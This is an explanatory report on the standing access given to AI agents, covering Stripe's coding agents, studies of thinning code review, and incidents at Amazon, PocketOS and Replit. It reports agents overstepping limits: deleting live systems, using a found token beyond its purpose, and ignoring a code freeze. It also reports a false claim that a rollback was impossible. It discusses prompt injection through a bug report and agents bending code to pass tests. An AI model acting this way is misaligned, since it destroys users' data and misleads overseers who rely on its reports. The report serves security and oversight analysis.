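# Standing Access Held by Deployed AI Agents, 2024 to 2026

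## What standing access is and how to describe it

An AI agent that receives a complaint about a pair of shoes can refund the customer by sending a request to the shop's payment system, possibly before anyone at the shop has read the complaint. A chatbot can only draft a letter promising the refund, even though it may run on the same language model. The agent can issue the refund because somebody at the shop gave it permission to act on a live system, and that permission often stays in force after the refund has gone through.

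Standing access is permission that lasts between tasks until someone withdraws it. Between 2024 and 2026, companies and governments gave standing access to AI agents that edit code, run cloud systems, make payments, work inside customer accounts and handle public casework. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools; a system that only answers in text is a chat tool. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets login standards, makes the same distinction. WorkOS, which sells login software to businesses, contributed South's time. A ministry that signs a purchase contract gains the right to use a model, but the contract alone gives no software permission to change anything.

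### How software decides who may do what

Most business systems rely on an identity, which is the name under which the system files a person or program; a credential, which is the password, key or token it uses to recognise who is acting; a list of the identity's permissions; and a log of what happened under each identity. When a payment company receives a refund request, its software checks the credential, looks up the permissions, carries out or refuses the request, and logs it, without checking whether the customer deserves the money.

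Read access lets the holder of a credential view something, and write access lets the holder change, create or delete it. For example, according to *Restricted API keys*, a documentation page from the payment processor Stripe, a shop's administrator can create a key and set None, Read or Write for each type of record, and Write always includes Read. An unrestricted secret key lets any person, agent or system that holds it do anything in the account, from reading customer data to sending out money. The settings on a restricted key don't limit amounts, so a key with Write on refunds can refund 5 dollars or 5,000 dollars. A shop that wants a limit has to enforce it elsewhere, for instance in its own software between the agent and Stripe.

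The limit could also sit in the agent's instructions ("never refund more than 50 dollars"), but it is much weaker there, because the agent may misread the instruction or a customer may talk it into an exception. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) illustrates the problem with an invented case. Five other national agencies co-wrote the guidance, including CISA (2026) in the United States, which announced it on 1 May. An organisation gives an agent that installs security patches broad write access to its computers' files. An insider with no special rights asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, regardless of what the organisation intended when it set them.

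### Whose permission the agent uses

An agent can work under its user's own login. It runs on an employee's computer, in that employee's account, and can do whatever the employee can do. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two specialists at the US standards agency, describes giving agents personal and work credentials as a convenient practice that has quickly become common. But South notes that systems often record an agent's request just as they would the user's, so an investigator cannot tell afterwards which of them acted. Delegation avoids this problem because the user passes on some of their rights through a token that names both the user and the agent. Microsoft sells this as "delegated access", and according to its *What are agent identities*, the user controls which rights the agent receives.

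The agent can instead have its own account, with rights that an administrator grants it directly. Microsoft's *Key concepts* gives the examples of agents that monitor network logs or manage infrastructure with no person signed in. The log should then name the agent, but an agent at a Microsoft customer may also hold a user account, and Microsoft acknowledges that one of its activity logs records requests from such accounts as requests from users. To tell which requests came from agents, an administrator has to compare that log with the sign-in records.

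The third route is through an outside vendor, whose software acts with a credential that the customer's administrator creates and hands over. Sema4.ai sells a platform for building agents. According to its help page *Stripe*, an administrator, usually in finance, generates a restricted key and pastes it into the platform, and everyone who builds agents there uses that single credential. The connection currently only reads customers and invoices. Lago, a billing-software vendor, asks its customers for Write permission on six types of Stripe record, including refunds. Its help page does not describe the product as an AI agent, but a key with those permissions would work equally well for one. In both cases the vendor holds a copy of the credential, so the customer's security depends on the vendor's.

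### How long it lasts and who agrees

Security engineers call the alternative to standing access just-in-time access. The system issues a credential for one task, and the credential expires when the task ends. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors recommend this for agents, along with withdrawing any extra rights as soon as the sub-task that needed them is over. Many deployments use long-lived keys instead because, as NIST observes, giving an agent one is often the fastest way to get it working at all. Anyone who obtains a copy of such a key can use it.

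An expiry date alone doesn't show whether an agent has standing access. A token that expires every hour but renews automatically still gives the agent standing access, because the permission behind it never expires. Standing access can also arise by accident. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a support agent's permissions are checked once, at start-up, and the agent relies on the stored result from then on. An attacker who compromises a scheduling tool connected to the agent can then call account functions that should require a fresh check each time, and from there reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

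The usual way to prevent this is to give every program only the permissions it needs. Agents make that rule hard to follow, because nobody can list in advance everything a flexible system will need to do. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to handle this problem and how to issue and revoke an agent's keys. The project has since released a summary of the replies, and its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. The page's title now uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".

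An approval step requires a human to agree before an agent's action takes effect. According to Stripe's *API keys*, a customer can tag a key as belonging to an autonomous agent. Stripe then holds sensitive actions until a designated reviewer approves them. By default, these include refunds, payouts and changes to the account's configuration. The tag is voluntary, so these rules don't automatically apply to an agent using an untagged key.

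Review after the event is cheaper and faster than prior approval because the action takes effect at once and someone reads the log later. It protects well against mistakes that staff can undo but badly against others, which is why the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners reserve prior approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. They say the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Prior approval becomes less reliable when an agent asks too often, because its user learns to click "allow" without looking. NIST compares this to attacks that send login prompts to someone's phone until the victim taps yes. South expects users to face thousands of such requests as agents multiply. Prior approval is likely to catch much when a reviewer sees five requests a day, but not when they see five hundred.

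Where an agent works matters as much as what it may do there. Production means the live systems that serve real users and hold real data. An isolated environment is a machine or network cut off from production. Stripe, for example, issues separate keys for its sandbox and its live system. Card networks process no payments in the sandbox, and a sandbox key cannot reach live records. An agent with full write access to a sandbox can destroy its contents without affecting customers.

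Revocation is the withdrawal of access, including the work of replacing what depended on it. The withdrawal can take a few clicks. When an administrator expires a Stripe key, any code that used it stops working until someone creates a new key and updates the code. South argues that when an organisation retires an agent or suspects that someone has hijacked it, the organisation must cancel the current credential and delete the agent's identity across every connected system, because anyone who finds leftover entitlements could use them.

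### Five facts about a fifty-dollar refund

Five facts describe an agent's access well enough to compare deployments: what the agent can change, whose credentials it uses and for how long, who must approve its actions, how many organisations the same model or vendor reaches, and how the access ends and with what consequences. For example, a hypothetical shop's support agent can issue refunds of up to 50 dollars each. It has its own key, the shop's software refuses larger refunds, no one approves individual refunds, and the agent works only for this shop. It issues 20 refunds in a busy hour, so it can give away at most 1,000 dollars an hour. If it starts approving every complaint at eight in the evening, the shop could lose up to 12,000 dollars before the manager returns at eight the next morning.

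If the shop's software also enforces a daily total of 2,000 dollars, the most the agent can lose in one night is roughly that amount, or twice that if the count resets at midnight, even though the limit on each refund is unchanged. The daily total also protects the shop if a faulty agent issues more than 20 refunds an hour, a possibility the first calculation ignored. If the shop instead moves the 50-dollar limit from its software to the agent's written instructions, the most the agent can lose on one complaint becomes whatever that customer paid.

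If the agent used the finance manager's login instead of its own key, its daily work would look the same, but it could do everything she can, which may include sending money to a new bank account. The log would also show her name beside every action the agent took. If the system instead issued a new key for each complaint and cancelled it after ten minutes, a thief who copied the key could use it for ten minutes at most.

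If a clerk must approve every refund, the shop loses nothing overnight, but customers wait until morning. Approval prevents losses only if the clerk reads the requests, and she may well stop reading them when 20 arrive an hour and nearly all are legitimate. If she instead reviews the log at the start of the day, she finds the problem quickly, but the shop has already paid out the money and has to ask customers to return it.

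If a vendor runs the same agent for 300 shops, no single shop loses more than before, but a fault that strikes them all on the same night costs 3.6 million dollars. When organisations share a vendor, a thief who breaks into the vendor's systems may collect all 300 keys. When they share only a model family, meaning the successive and sibling models that one provider sells under one name, such as Claude or GPT, the keys stay separate. But a deceptive complaint that fools the agent in one shop will probably fool the agents in others, including those bought from rival vendors.

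In the original shop, the manager can end the agent's access quickly by expiring the key and having two clerks take over the refunds. Two years later the clerks may have left, and the shop must hire and train people before it can manage without the agent. Replacing a key immediately can also disrupt a business. Stripe lets an old key and its replacement both work for up to seven days so that a business can switch over without interruption, but a business that suspects theft has to expire the old key at once, and whatever still uses it will fail.

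The agencies' 2026 guidance would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and rule out broad or unrestricted access. The original refund agent arguably meets that standard, but it plainly does not once it has the finance manager's login, even though its job description is the same.

The same facts matter to a disagreement about power as well as to security. People often hold power through their position. A payments clerk can move a company's money because of her job, and her successor gains the same ability. Some writers think deployed AI systems already occupy positions in this sense, since a refund agent has the clerk's permissions and her role in the work. Others may reply that an agent is just configured software, and holds no power, if one administrator can cancel its key in a minute. How well either description fits an agent depends on its footing, which means what its access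 already lets it do inside an institution and how hard that access is to withdraw.

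## Write access to code: unattended agents at Stripe

A refund agent changes one payment at a time, but an agent with write access to a payment company's code can change how the company handles every payment if its change gets past tests and reviewers. Stripe lets agents it calls minions write part of its software, subject to these checks. Stripe engineer Alistair Gray explains how the minions work in *Minions*, two posts on the company's engineering blog.

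According to the later post, Stripe merges over 1,300 pull requests each week that minions wrote entirely. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, submitted for review before it is merged. Solmaz (2026), a developer who is building similar tools, reproduces a Stripe announcement of 19 February 2026 with the same figure, up from 1,000 the week before. Stripe does not seem to have published a newer count. It doesn't sell the minions, but it sells payment services to businesses that build agents, and both posts end by advertising jobs. Stripe doesn't say how many pull requests its engineers merge in total, so the minions' share could be large or modest.

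### From a Slack message to a merged change

A run usually begins in Slack, the workplace chat service. An engineer reading a thread about a bug tags the minion app and describes the change she wants, and the agent receives the whole thread with its links. Engineers can also start a run from Stripe's internal documentation or ticketing pages. When Stripe's test system finds a "flaky" test, which sometimes passes and sometimes fails, it files a ticket with a button, and a minion starts work on a fix only when a person presses it.

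The run gets its own machine, a rented Amazon server that Stripe calls a devbox. Stripe prepares a pool of devboxes in advance, with recent copies of its code loaded, so that one is ready within ten seconds. Stripe's human engineers write most of their code on the same kind of machine. Many use a fresh one for each task, and an engineer might have half a dozen running at a time.

In late 2024, Stripe adapted the software that drives the agent from goose, a coding agent made by the payments company Block. Like other coding agents, it works in a loop. A language model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a test, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action until it reports that the task is done. Stripe runs this loop inside a fixed plan that it calls a blueprint. In steps with names like "Implement task", the model decides what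 to read and write. Other steps, such as pushing the change, are ordinary code that runs without the model. The linters, which are programs that check code for style errors and common mistakes, also run this way, so the model cannot skip them.

Stripe has over three million automated tests. After a quick local check, the run pushes its work to a branch, a version of the code kept separate from the main one, and the test system runs the relevant tests. Some failing tests come with an automatic fix. Any other failure goes back to the agent, which gets one more attempt. The run stops after the second round, whether or not the tests pass, and the branch returns to the engineer who asked for it. Stripe says it limits the rounds because each one takes time and money and later ones achieve less. The limit probably helps safety too, because an agent with unlimited attempts may distort the code to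 make the tests pass, and a cap brings in a person before that happens.

The engineer then reads the result. If it looks good, she opens the pull request and asks another Stripe engineer to review it. If it doesn't, she can give the minion further instructions or finish the work by hand, in which case the change no longer counts towards the 1,300. So two people normally look at a minion's change before it merges, but the first asked for it and wants it done. Strictly speaking, the approval step is the colleague's review.

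Minions do best on well-defined jobs such as adjusting configuration, upgrading the outside libraries Stripe's code depends on, and small clean-ups, according to InfoQ's *Stripe Engineers Deploy Minions, Autonomous Agents Producing Thousands of Pull Requests Weekly*, a trade-press account from March 2026. A one-line configuration change and a new payment feature each count as one pull request, so 1,300 a week may represent less work than it seems to. Stripe hasn't published the sizes of these pull requests.

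### Why nobody confirms the agent's commands

Minions run with full permissions on Stripe's devboxes and never ask before running a command, whereas coding agents on a developer's laptop often do. Stripe can allow this because devboxes sit in its testing environment, with no real user data, no access to production services and no open access to the internet. A minion that deletes everything it can reach destroys a test machine that Stripe can replace in ten seconds. On a laptop, the same mistake could affect anything the engineer's personal credentials can access, a risk Stripe cites as a reason for isolation. Agents at other companies have deleted live data using similar credentials. Stripe built its isolated machines years before the minions, so that human engineers could experiment safely.

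The design also means that an engineer running six minions doesn't face the stream of permission requests that leads users to click "allow" without looking. She reviews each change once, when it is finished.

Stripe deliberately gives minions some access outside the isolated devbox, because they need tickets, internal documents and build results. They get it through Toolshed, an internal server that offers nearly 500 tools for Stripe's own systems and for outside services the company uses. Each agent gets only a subset of these tools. Minions start with a small one, and engineers can add groups of tools to their own minions. Stripe says it does this because agents perform better with fewer tools to choose from, but a small subset also limits what a faulty minion can touch. A separate security framework blocks destructive tool calls. Stripe doesn't publish the framework's rules, so an outsider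 can't tell whether, for example, closing a colleague's ticket counts as destructive.

Toolshed serves hundreds of Stripe's agents, and engineers can easily add tools to it. Many of those agents may need only a configuration change to use a new tool. A whole group of agents could therefore gain broader access through small changes that nobody would describe as granting permission.

The tools and links also bring in text that strangers may have written. Suppose a customer's bug report contains a hidden instruction to weaken a security check, and an engineer pastes the report into the thread that starts a minion. The devbox would stop the minion from fetching customer records or sending Stripe's code to an outside server, but not from writing the weaker check into its pull request, where the reviewer would have to notice it.

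Tests run the agent's code before any person has read it, and the full test suite is too large to run on the devbox. Stripe describes the isolation of the devboxes in detail, but not that of the machines that run the full suite. It may well isolate those machines too, but if they held broader credentials than the devboxes, a bad change could do damage before it reached a reviewer.

### What reaches the payment system

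Stripe's code moves well over $1 trillion in payments a year, according to the minion posts. In another post from the company's engineers, *How Stripe uses graph search and state machines*, Mehta and Samant (2026) report that its databases processed $1.9 trillion in payments in 2025. A minion has no direct access to this money and can write code only to a branch. But once a reviewer approves the change and it merges, the minion's code runs with all the permissions of the payment software around it. If a minion introduced a rounding error into a currency conversion and the tests missed it, customers would pay the wrong amounts.

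Each devbox is disposable, but minions have standing permission to take a new one and push another branch. Their changes reach production only if a person approves them. Stripe doesn't disclose which account pushes the branches or how long its credential lasts. Only Stripe runs minions, but a fault in the code they change could affect any business that takes payments through Stripe.

Stripe could withdraw the access quickly by switching off the app and the other ways of starting a run. Its engineers would keep the same machines, tests and coding rules, most of which Stripe built for people first, and could still use the commercial agents Cursor and Claude Code. Stripe would lose the 1,300 weekly changes unless someone else wrote them. Code already merged would stay in place, and if Stripe came to distrust the minions' past work, finding and re-examining tens of thousands of changes would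 take far longer than withdrawing the access.

This arrangement therefore depends heavily on human review. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 1,300 pull requests a week would take 325 hours, the full working time of about eight engineers, on top of the first reading by the person who started the run. Stripe says that people review every pull request, but not how long reviews take or how often reviewers reject one.

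### Review when the volume doubles

The best evidence on how well code review holds up comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized software company other than Stripe. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of the coding tools. The company, which remains anonymous, gave the researchers its records but took no part in the analysis. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

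The company roughly met its target. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests carried the company's "created by AI" label. To estimate how much of the rise came from the tools, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using them, excluding changes that affected their colleagues in the same months. Their cautious estimate is an increase of about one and a half times. They consider even that close to an upper bound for the industry, because the company was so well placed to benefit.

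Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without commenting stayed at about half. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, with no human approval step.

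The number of pull requests without human review grew faster than their share, because total volume also grew. If the starting figures hold for early 2025, 11 of every 100 pull requests at that time had no human review. By April 2026, those 100 had become 310, of which about 99 had no human review, a ninefold increase. The number with a written human comment also rose, but only from 39 to about 65.

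Review thinned for human-written and AI-written changes alike, which suggests that reviewers ran short of time rather than came to trust AI code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-labelled ones were no less likely to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar spread in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests that used AI, and to 46% on those that didn't. But pull requests with traces of AI were less likely to get any human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. A company with rules about review may treat both kinds of code more evenly than a loose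 collection of projects does.

At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change declined slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is fair evidence against a sudden collapse in code quality, but weak evidence that the lost review didn't matter. The researchers acknowledge that their measures miss outages, security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain. Review at a payment company exists largely to catch rare, expensive errors, which a short record of undone changes would hardly reveal.

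On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, agents' work seems to meet less resistance. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all the agents it examined merged faster, on average, than those from people. The paper suggests that agents may get narrower tasks. Part of the explanation may also be that nobody reviews their pull requests closely. In projects that receive pull requests from both agents and people, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found some recorded review on 71% of the agents', slightly more than on people's. But every reviewer was an agent in 58% of those reviewed cases, so people left a recorded review on only about 30% of all the agents' pull requests.

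These figures are a lower bound on human attention, because a maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without leaving a comment. The same caution applies to *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which examined 364 merged pull requests from agents and found no visible exchange or correction in 79% of them. A person visibly intervened in one of the 167 from OpenAI's Codex.

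Even a recorded human review may rely partly on AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a developer survey in which 79% of respondents used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and between 13% and 23% let it write review comments on its own. Interviews suggested that rising volume pushes developers towards AI review. The survey found no sign that AI review removes the difficulty.

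Some engineers now merge code so fast that traditional review is hard to imagine. *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026) is an engineer's account of work at Imprint, where he merged 170 pull requests in his best seven days that November, 153 of them written on the company's in-house agent system. About 150 went into production automatically, though not all of them became visible to users. A colleague who spent a 40-hour week reviewing only those 170 pull requests would have about 14 minutes for each. Eight engineers merging at that rate would match Stripe's February figure for the whole company.

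### Agents in public code

Stripe's code is private, like that of most companies, so counts of how widely agents write software come mainly from GitHub. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, cites GitHub's annual report for 2026 as saying that agents started over 40% of pull requests in September, up from 17% in March. GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, have an interest in this trend because GitHub sells the coding agent Copilot. Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom*, a summary for founders, reports from the same document that agents opened about 9% of pull requests in construction, the highest share of any industry. The two figures can both be true only if they count different things, perhaps because the industry figures cover a narrower set of accounts or use a stricter definition of "opened".

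Independent researchers look for traces of agents in the code itself. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for four kinds of trace: instruction files that agents read, such as CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code; commits (saved sets of changes) that list an agent as co-author; branches whose names begin with an agent's name; and pull requests with a label attached by an agent. They compiled nearly 200 such signs for 63 tools. Two of the researchers checked samples of about 400 files, commits and pull requests by hand and found outright errors in at most 2% of any sample. The study covered only projects with at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits, a tiny and unusually active part of the site. By February 2026, between 22% and 29% of these projects showed traces of agents.

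In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), Robbes and colleagues applied the same method to 12,794 projects created after late August 2025. By their conservative estimate, 72% had adopted agents, compared with 26% of the older projects in an updated count. As they acknowledge, the threshold of 100 commits probably inflates the newer figure somewhat, because a project only a few months old reaches it more easily with an agent's help.

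They also measured how much of the work agents did. Agents assisted over a fifth of the commits in 41% of the newer projects, compared with 21% of the older ones. The paper describes the 41% as a share of all the newer projects, but the same breakdown puts only 23% in the group with no agent-assisted commits, while 28% of all the newer projects show no trace of agents. The percentages must therefore describe mainly the projects that had adopted agents. That would mean agents assisted over a fifth of the commits in roughly 30% of all the newer projects.

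Among the companies that build the models, Google says AI writes 75% of its code and Anthropic says over 80%. Both companies counted these shares themselves, and both sell coding agents. At the anonymous company studied by He et al., about 90% of pull requests carry an AI label. This shows that such levels are possible outside the AI labs, though a label on a pull request is a looser measure than a share of code.

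### What a trace shows about permission

None of these figures counts agents with standing access. A trace shows that an agent contributed to a project, but the project may have given it no permission. A developer can add a CLAUDE.md file and use the agent only to answer questions about the code. A commit with a co-author line usually names the developer as the main author and the agent second. Because the agent works under the developer's login, the record doesn't show which of them pushed the commit.

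Public projects widen the gap, because anyone can copy one into their own account, let an agent change the copy, and propose the result to the original. The agent then has write access only to the copy. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5% of the pull requests that people and AI produced together came from contributors it classes as non-owners of the code, many of whom presumably could not merge anything.

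Some traces are stronger evidence of access. Hosted agents such as Copilot can take a bug report and return a finished pull request without using a developer's laptop. To do that inside a project, the agent needs permission to push at least a branch. The project's settings determine whether it can go further. One project may require a second person's approval before any merge, as Stripe does, while another may let whoever started the agent merge its work without a second approval. The branch name would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which settings apply.

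Traces also miss agents that do have access. Users can switch off the co-author line, and some tools never add one. Robbes and colleagues found that the typical commit they had classed as human-written was 10 lines long in older projects and 29 in newer ones. They doubt that people suddenly began writing so much more at once, and take the jump as a sign of hidden agents. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) studied code that sets up servers and networks, and counted 27,842 pull requests from "silent" agents separately from those that disclosed the agent's role. Projects merged 87% of the silent agents' pull requests and 79% of those from people. But within the same project, the silent agents' pull requests were about 4 points less likely to merge than people's, so their higher overall rate probably reflects which projects they went to.

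The configuration files that some agents use may be a better source on permission. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that these files can list which actions an agent may take without asking, which need a developer's approval and which it may never take, so researchers could compare projects that supervise agents closely with those that don't. But these lists govern only the agent's own software, not the login it runs under.

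## Credentials for live cloud systems: Amazon, PocketOS and Replit

An agent that runs under a production login can break a live system in seconds, without waiting for a code change to be merged. Between July 2025 and April 2026, agents deleted live systems or data at Amazon, at the small software company PocketOS, and in an app on the Replit platform. Each agent used permissions that someone had given it or that it had found.

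### Amazon's Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, some customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows them what they are spending. In February 2026 the Financial Times linked the outage to Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon both uses and sells. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report, in which four people familiar with the matter said the outage lasted 13 hours. The outage began after engineers let Kiro make changes and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up the system ran on.

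Rebuilding is an ordinary repair on a test system, where an hour of downtime matters little, but in production it leaves customers without the service until the rebuild finishes. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, describes the event as a teardown and replacement through CloudFormation, AWS's service for building systems from a template. Quinn advises companies on cutting their AWS bills and often criticizes Amazon.

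Amazon published a reply the day after the report, accepting that an interruption had occurred but disputing its cause and importance. It said the interruption affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions and that no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon called the interruption "brief" without giving a duration, so the 13-hour figure comes from the newspaper's sources. Amazon later told The Decoder that the region was in mainland China, where AWS has two. Quinn says, without giving a source, that customers lost Cost Explorer across all of AWS's mainland China operation. Both accounts could be right if one region served the tool to customers of the other.

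The harm was probably small, because most customers can wait a day to look at a spending chart. The same deletion in a storage or database service would have been far more serious.

The two accounts largely agree about the permissions. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and in its own post it blamed a misconfigured role (in AWS, a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on). So the agent appears to have had the engineer's permissions, which were broader than Amazon intended. Amazon hasn't said who configured the role or how long its credentials lasted.

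The engineer also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require, according to the newspaper. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, and that users configure which actions it can take. If so, someone either turned off that request for this kind of change or approved the deletion, perhaps without reading it closely. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", which suggests that the request had been turned off. Either way, only the person who had set the agent to work could have checked the deletion beforehand.

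Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. This is right about permissions, since an engineer who typed the deletion herself under the same role would not have been blocked either. But an engineer who knew that customers were using the system might well have looked for a smaller repair first. Engineers do sometimes delete production systems by mistake, and Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, though it offered no figures. Amazon's explanation shows why the deletion was possible, but its denial doesn't really address the newspaper's explanation of why it happened.

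Afterwards Amazon trained staff and made peer review mandatory for production access. The Decoder wrote that the timing fits poorly with the claim of user error. That seems too harsh, since companies often add safeguards after human mistakes, and a second reviewer would catch a careless engineer as well as a careless agent. The Stack raises a better objection, that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. A colleague who reviews each change would see the deletion before it happened, but if she approves only the engineer's access for the afternoon, the agent could still delete the environment during that time.

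The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving a different Amazon tool, Q Developer. In its post, Amazon called the claim that a second event had hit AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

In March 2026 there was a similar argument over outages on Amazon's shopping site. In a second rebuttal, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice a tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. By this account, the AI gave advice in a chat and the engineer held the access. Amazon also denied reports of new approval rules for engineers who use AI. However, Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. According to CNBC,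 someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss the incidents.

Amazon sells agents to AWS customers, so it has a commercial reason to keep AI out of the explanation. Quinn can't recall AWS ever demanding a correction over a routine outage. The newspaper's sources were anonymous employees of a company that was laying people off while pressing the rest to use AI tools, so they may have had grievances. Both sides accept that an agent used a role that was too broad and that there was no second approval, and these are the facts that matter most for access.

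### PocketOS and a token for web addresses

PocketOS makes the software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. A coding agent deleted its production database on Friday 24 April 2026, the date given on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the deletion on X about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

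The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, PocketOS's test copy of the system, it hit a mismatched credential. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it found a token in a file unrelated to the task and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production database, which was on that volume.

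Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services. He says nothing in Railway's process warned him that it could also delete data. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that Railway's API accepted it as it would from any script. The token covered the whole account, the broadest of Railway's four levels of access.

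Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have chosen a narrower token. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively unlimited and that customers have asked for better ones for years. Abdelwahab says that Railway already had tokens for a single workspace or project, and that a project token could cover just one environment, but he concedes that Railway's screens made the broadest choice the easiest. By his account, a token confined to staging should have stopped the deletion. As he describes them, though, these tokens limit only where the holder can act. He mentions limits on the type of action only for outside apps that a user authorises, whereas Stripe's restricted keys also limit what the holder can do. A Railway token for changing web addresses in production could presumably still have deleted production data.

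Railway's dashboard delayed every volume deletion by 48 hours, so anyone who deleted a volume there by mistake had two days to undo it. The programming interface, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. A person running a script with the same token would have had no more protection than the agent, but people usually use the dashboard.

Crane says that both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project instructions told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked. When he later asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can write a plausible explanation of a mistake from the conversation whether or not the explanation is true. His broader conclusion, that instructions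 guide a model but don't enforce limits on it, doesn't depend on the agent's explanation.

Railway kept its backups of the volume in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars at companies that had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild reservations from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Abdelwahab says Railway has since recovered all of PocketOS's data. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and by his account the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane's post predates the recovery, so the claim that nothing was lost comes from Railway.

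Railway then made its API wait 48 hours before completing any deletion, and delayed the deletion of backups as well. It also promised to make each token's scope clearer. The delay protects every Railway customer, since all of them had been exposed to instant deletion. It will help most when someone notices the loss quickly, which is nearly certain for a live database. An archive that nobody opens until the end of the quarter could be permanently deleted before anyone noticed. Crane could have cancelled the token quickly, but he didn't know what it allowed or that the agent would find it.

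### Replit's single database

The Replit agent already had access to its customer's production database, so it didn't need to search for a credential. Replit's customers, many of whom don't program, build apps by describing them to its agent. In July 2025, SaaStr, which runs a community for founders of software companies, was using Replit to build an app. SaaStr says that after nine days the agent deleted a production database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the deletion to 18 July.

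At the time, Replit used the same database for building an app and running it, so the connection the agent used for ordinary development also reached the live records. SaaStr admits it hadn't realised this, and doesn't say how long the deletion took. The agent's access seems to have lasted as long as the project, because it came with the app's set-up.

SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it. Both instructions existed only in the chat. SaaStr says that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the agent was able to run destructive commands after some of its queries came back empty. A human developer using the same connection could have done the same.

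The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he recovered the data by hand, according to Fortune (2025). SaaStr describes the false statement as deception but notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which makes an error at least as likely. Either way, an owner who believed the agent would have given up on recoverable data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted responsibility on X. In a post on 20 July, quoted by NDTV, he called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund, and said that Replit had started separating development and production databases that weekend. The separation started as a trial, and heise online reported that Replit expected to extend it to all users within weeks. Replit also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to its documentation, and announced a planning mode in which users can talk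 to the agent without letting it change anything.

Replit's agent can now read a live database through a read-only copy but cannot change it, according to Replit's *Development and production databases*. The agent can freely alter the development database. Changes to that database's structure, such as a deleted column, reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves. A user who renames a column and does not confirm the rename still loses the column's data.

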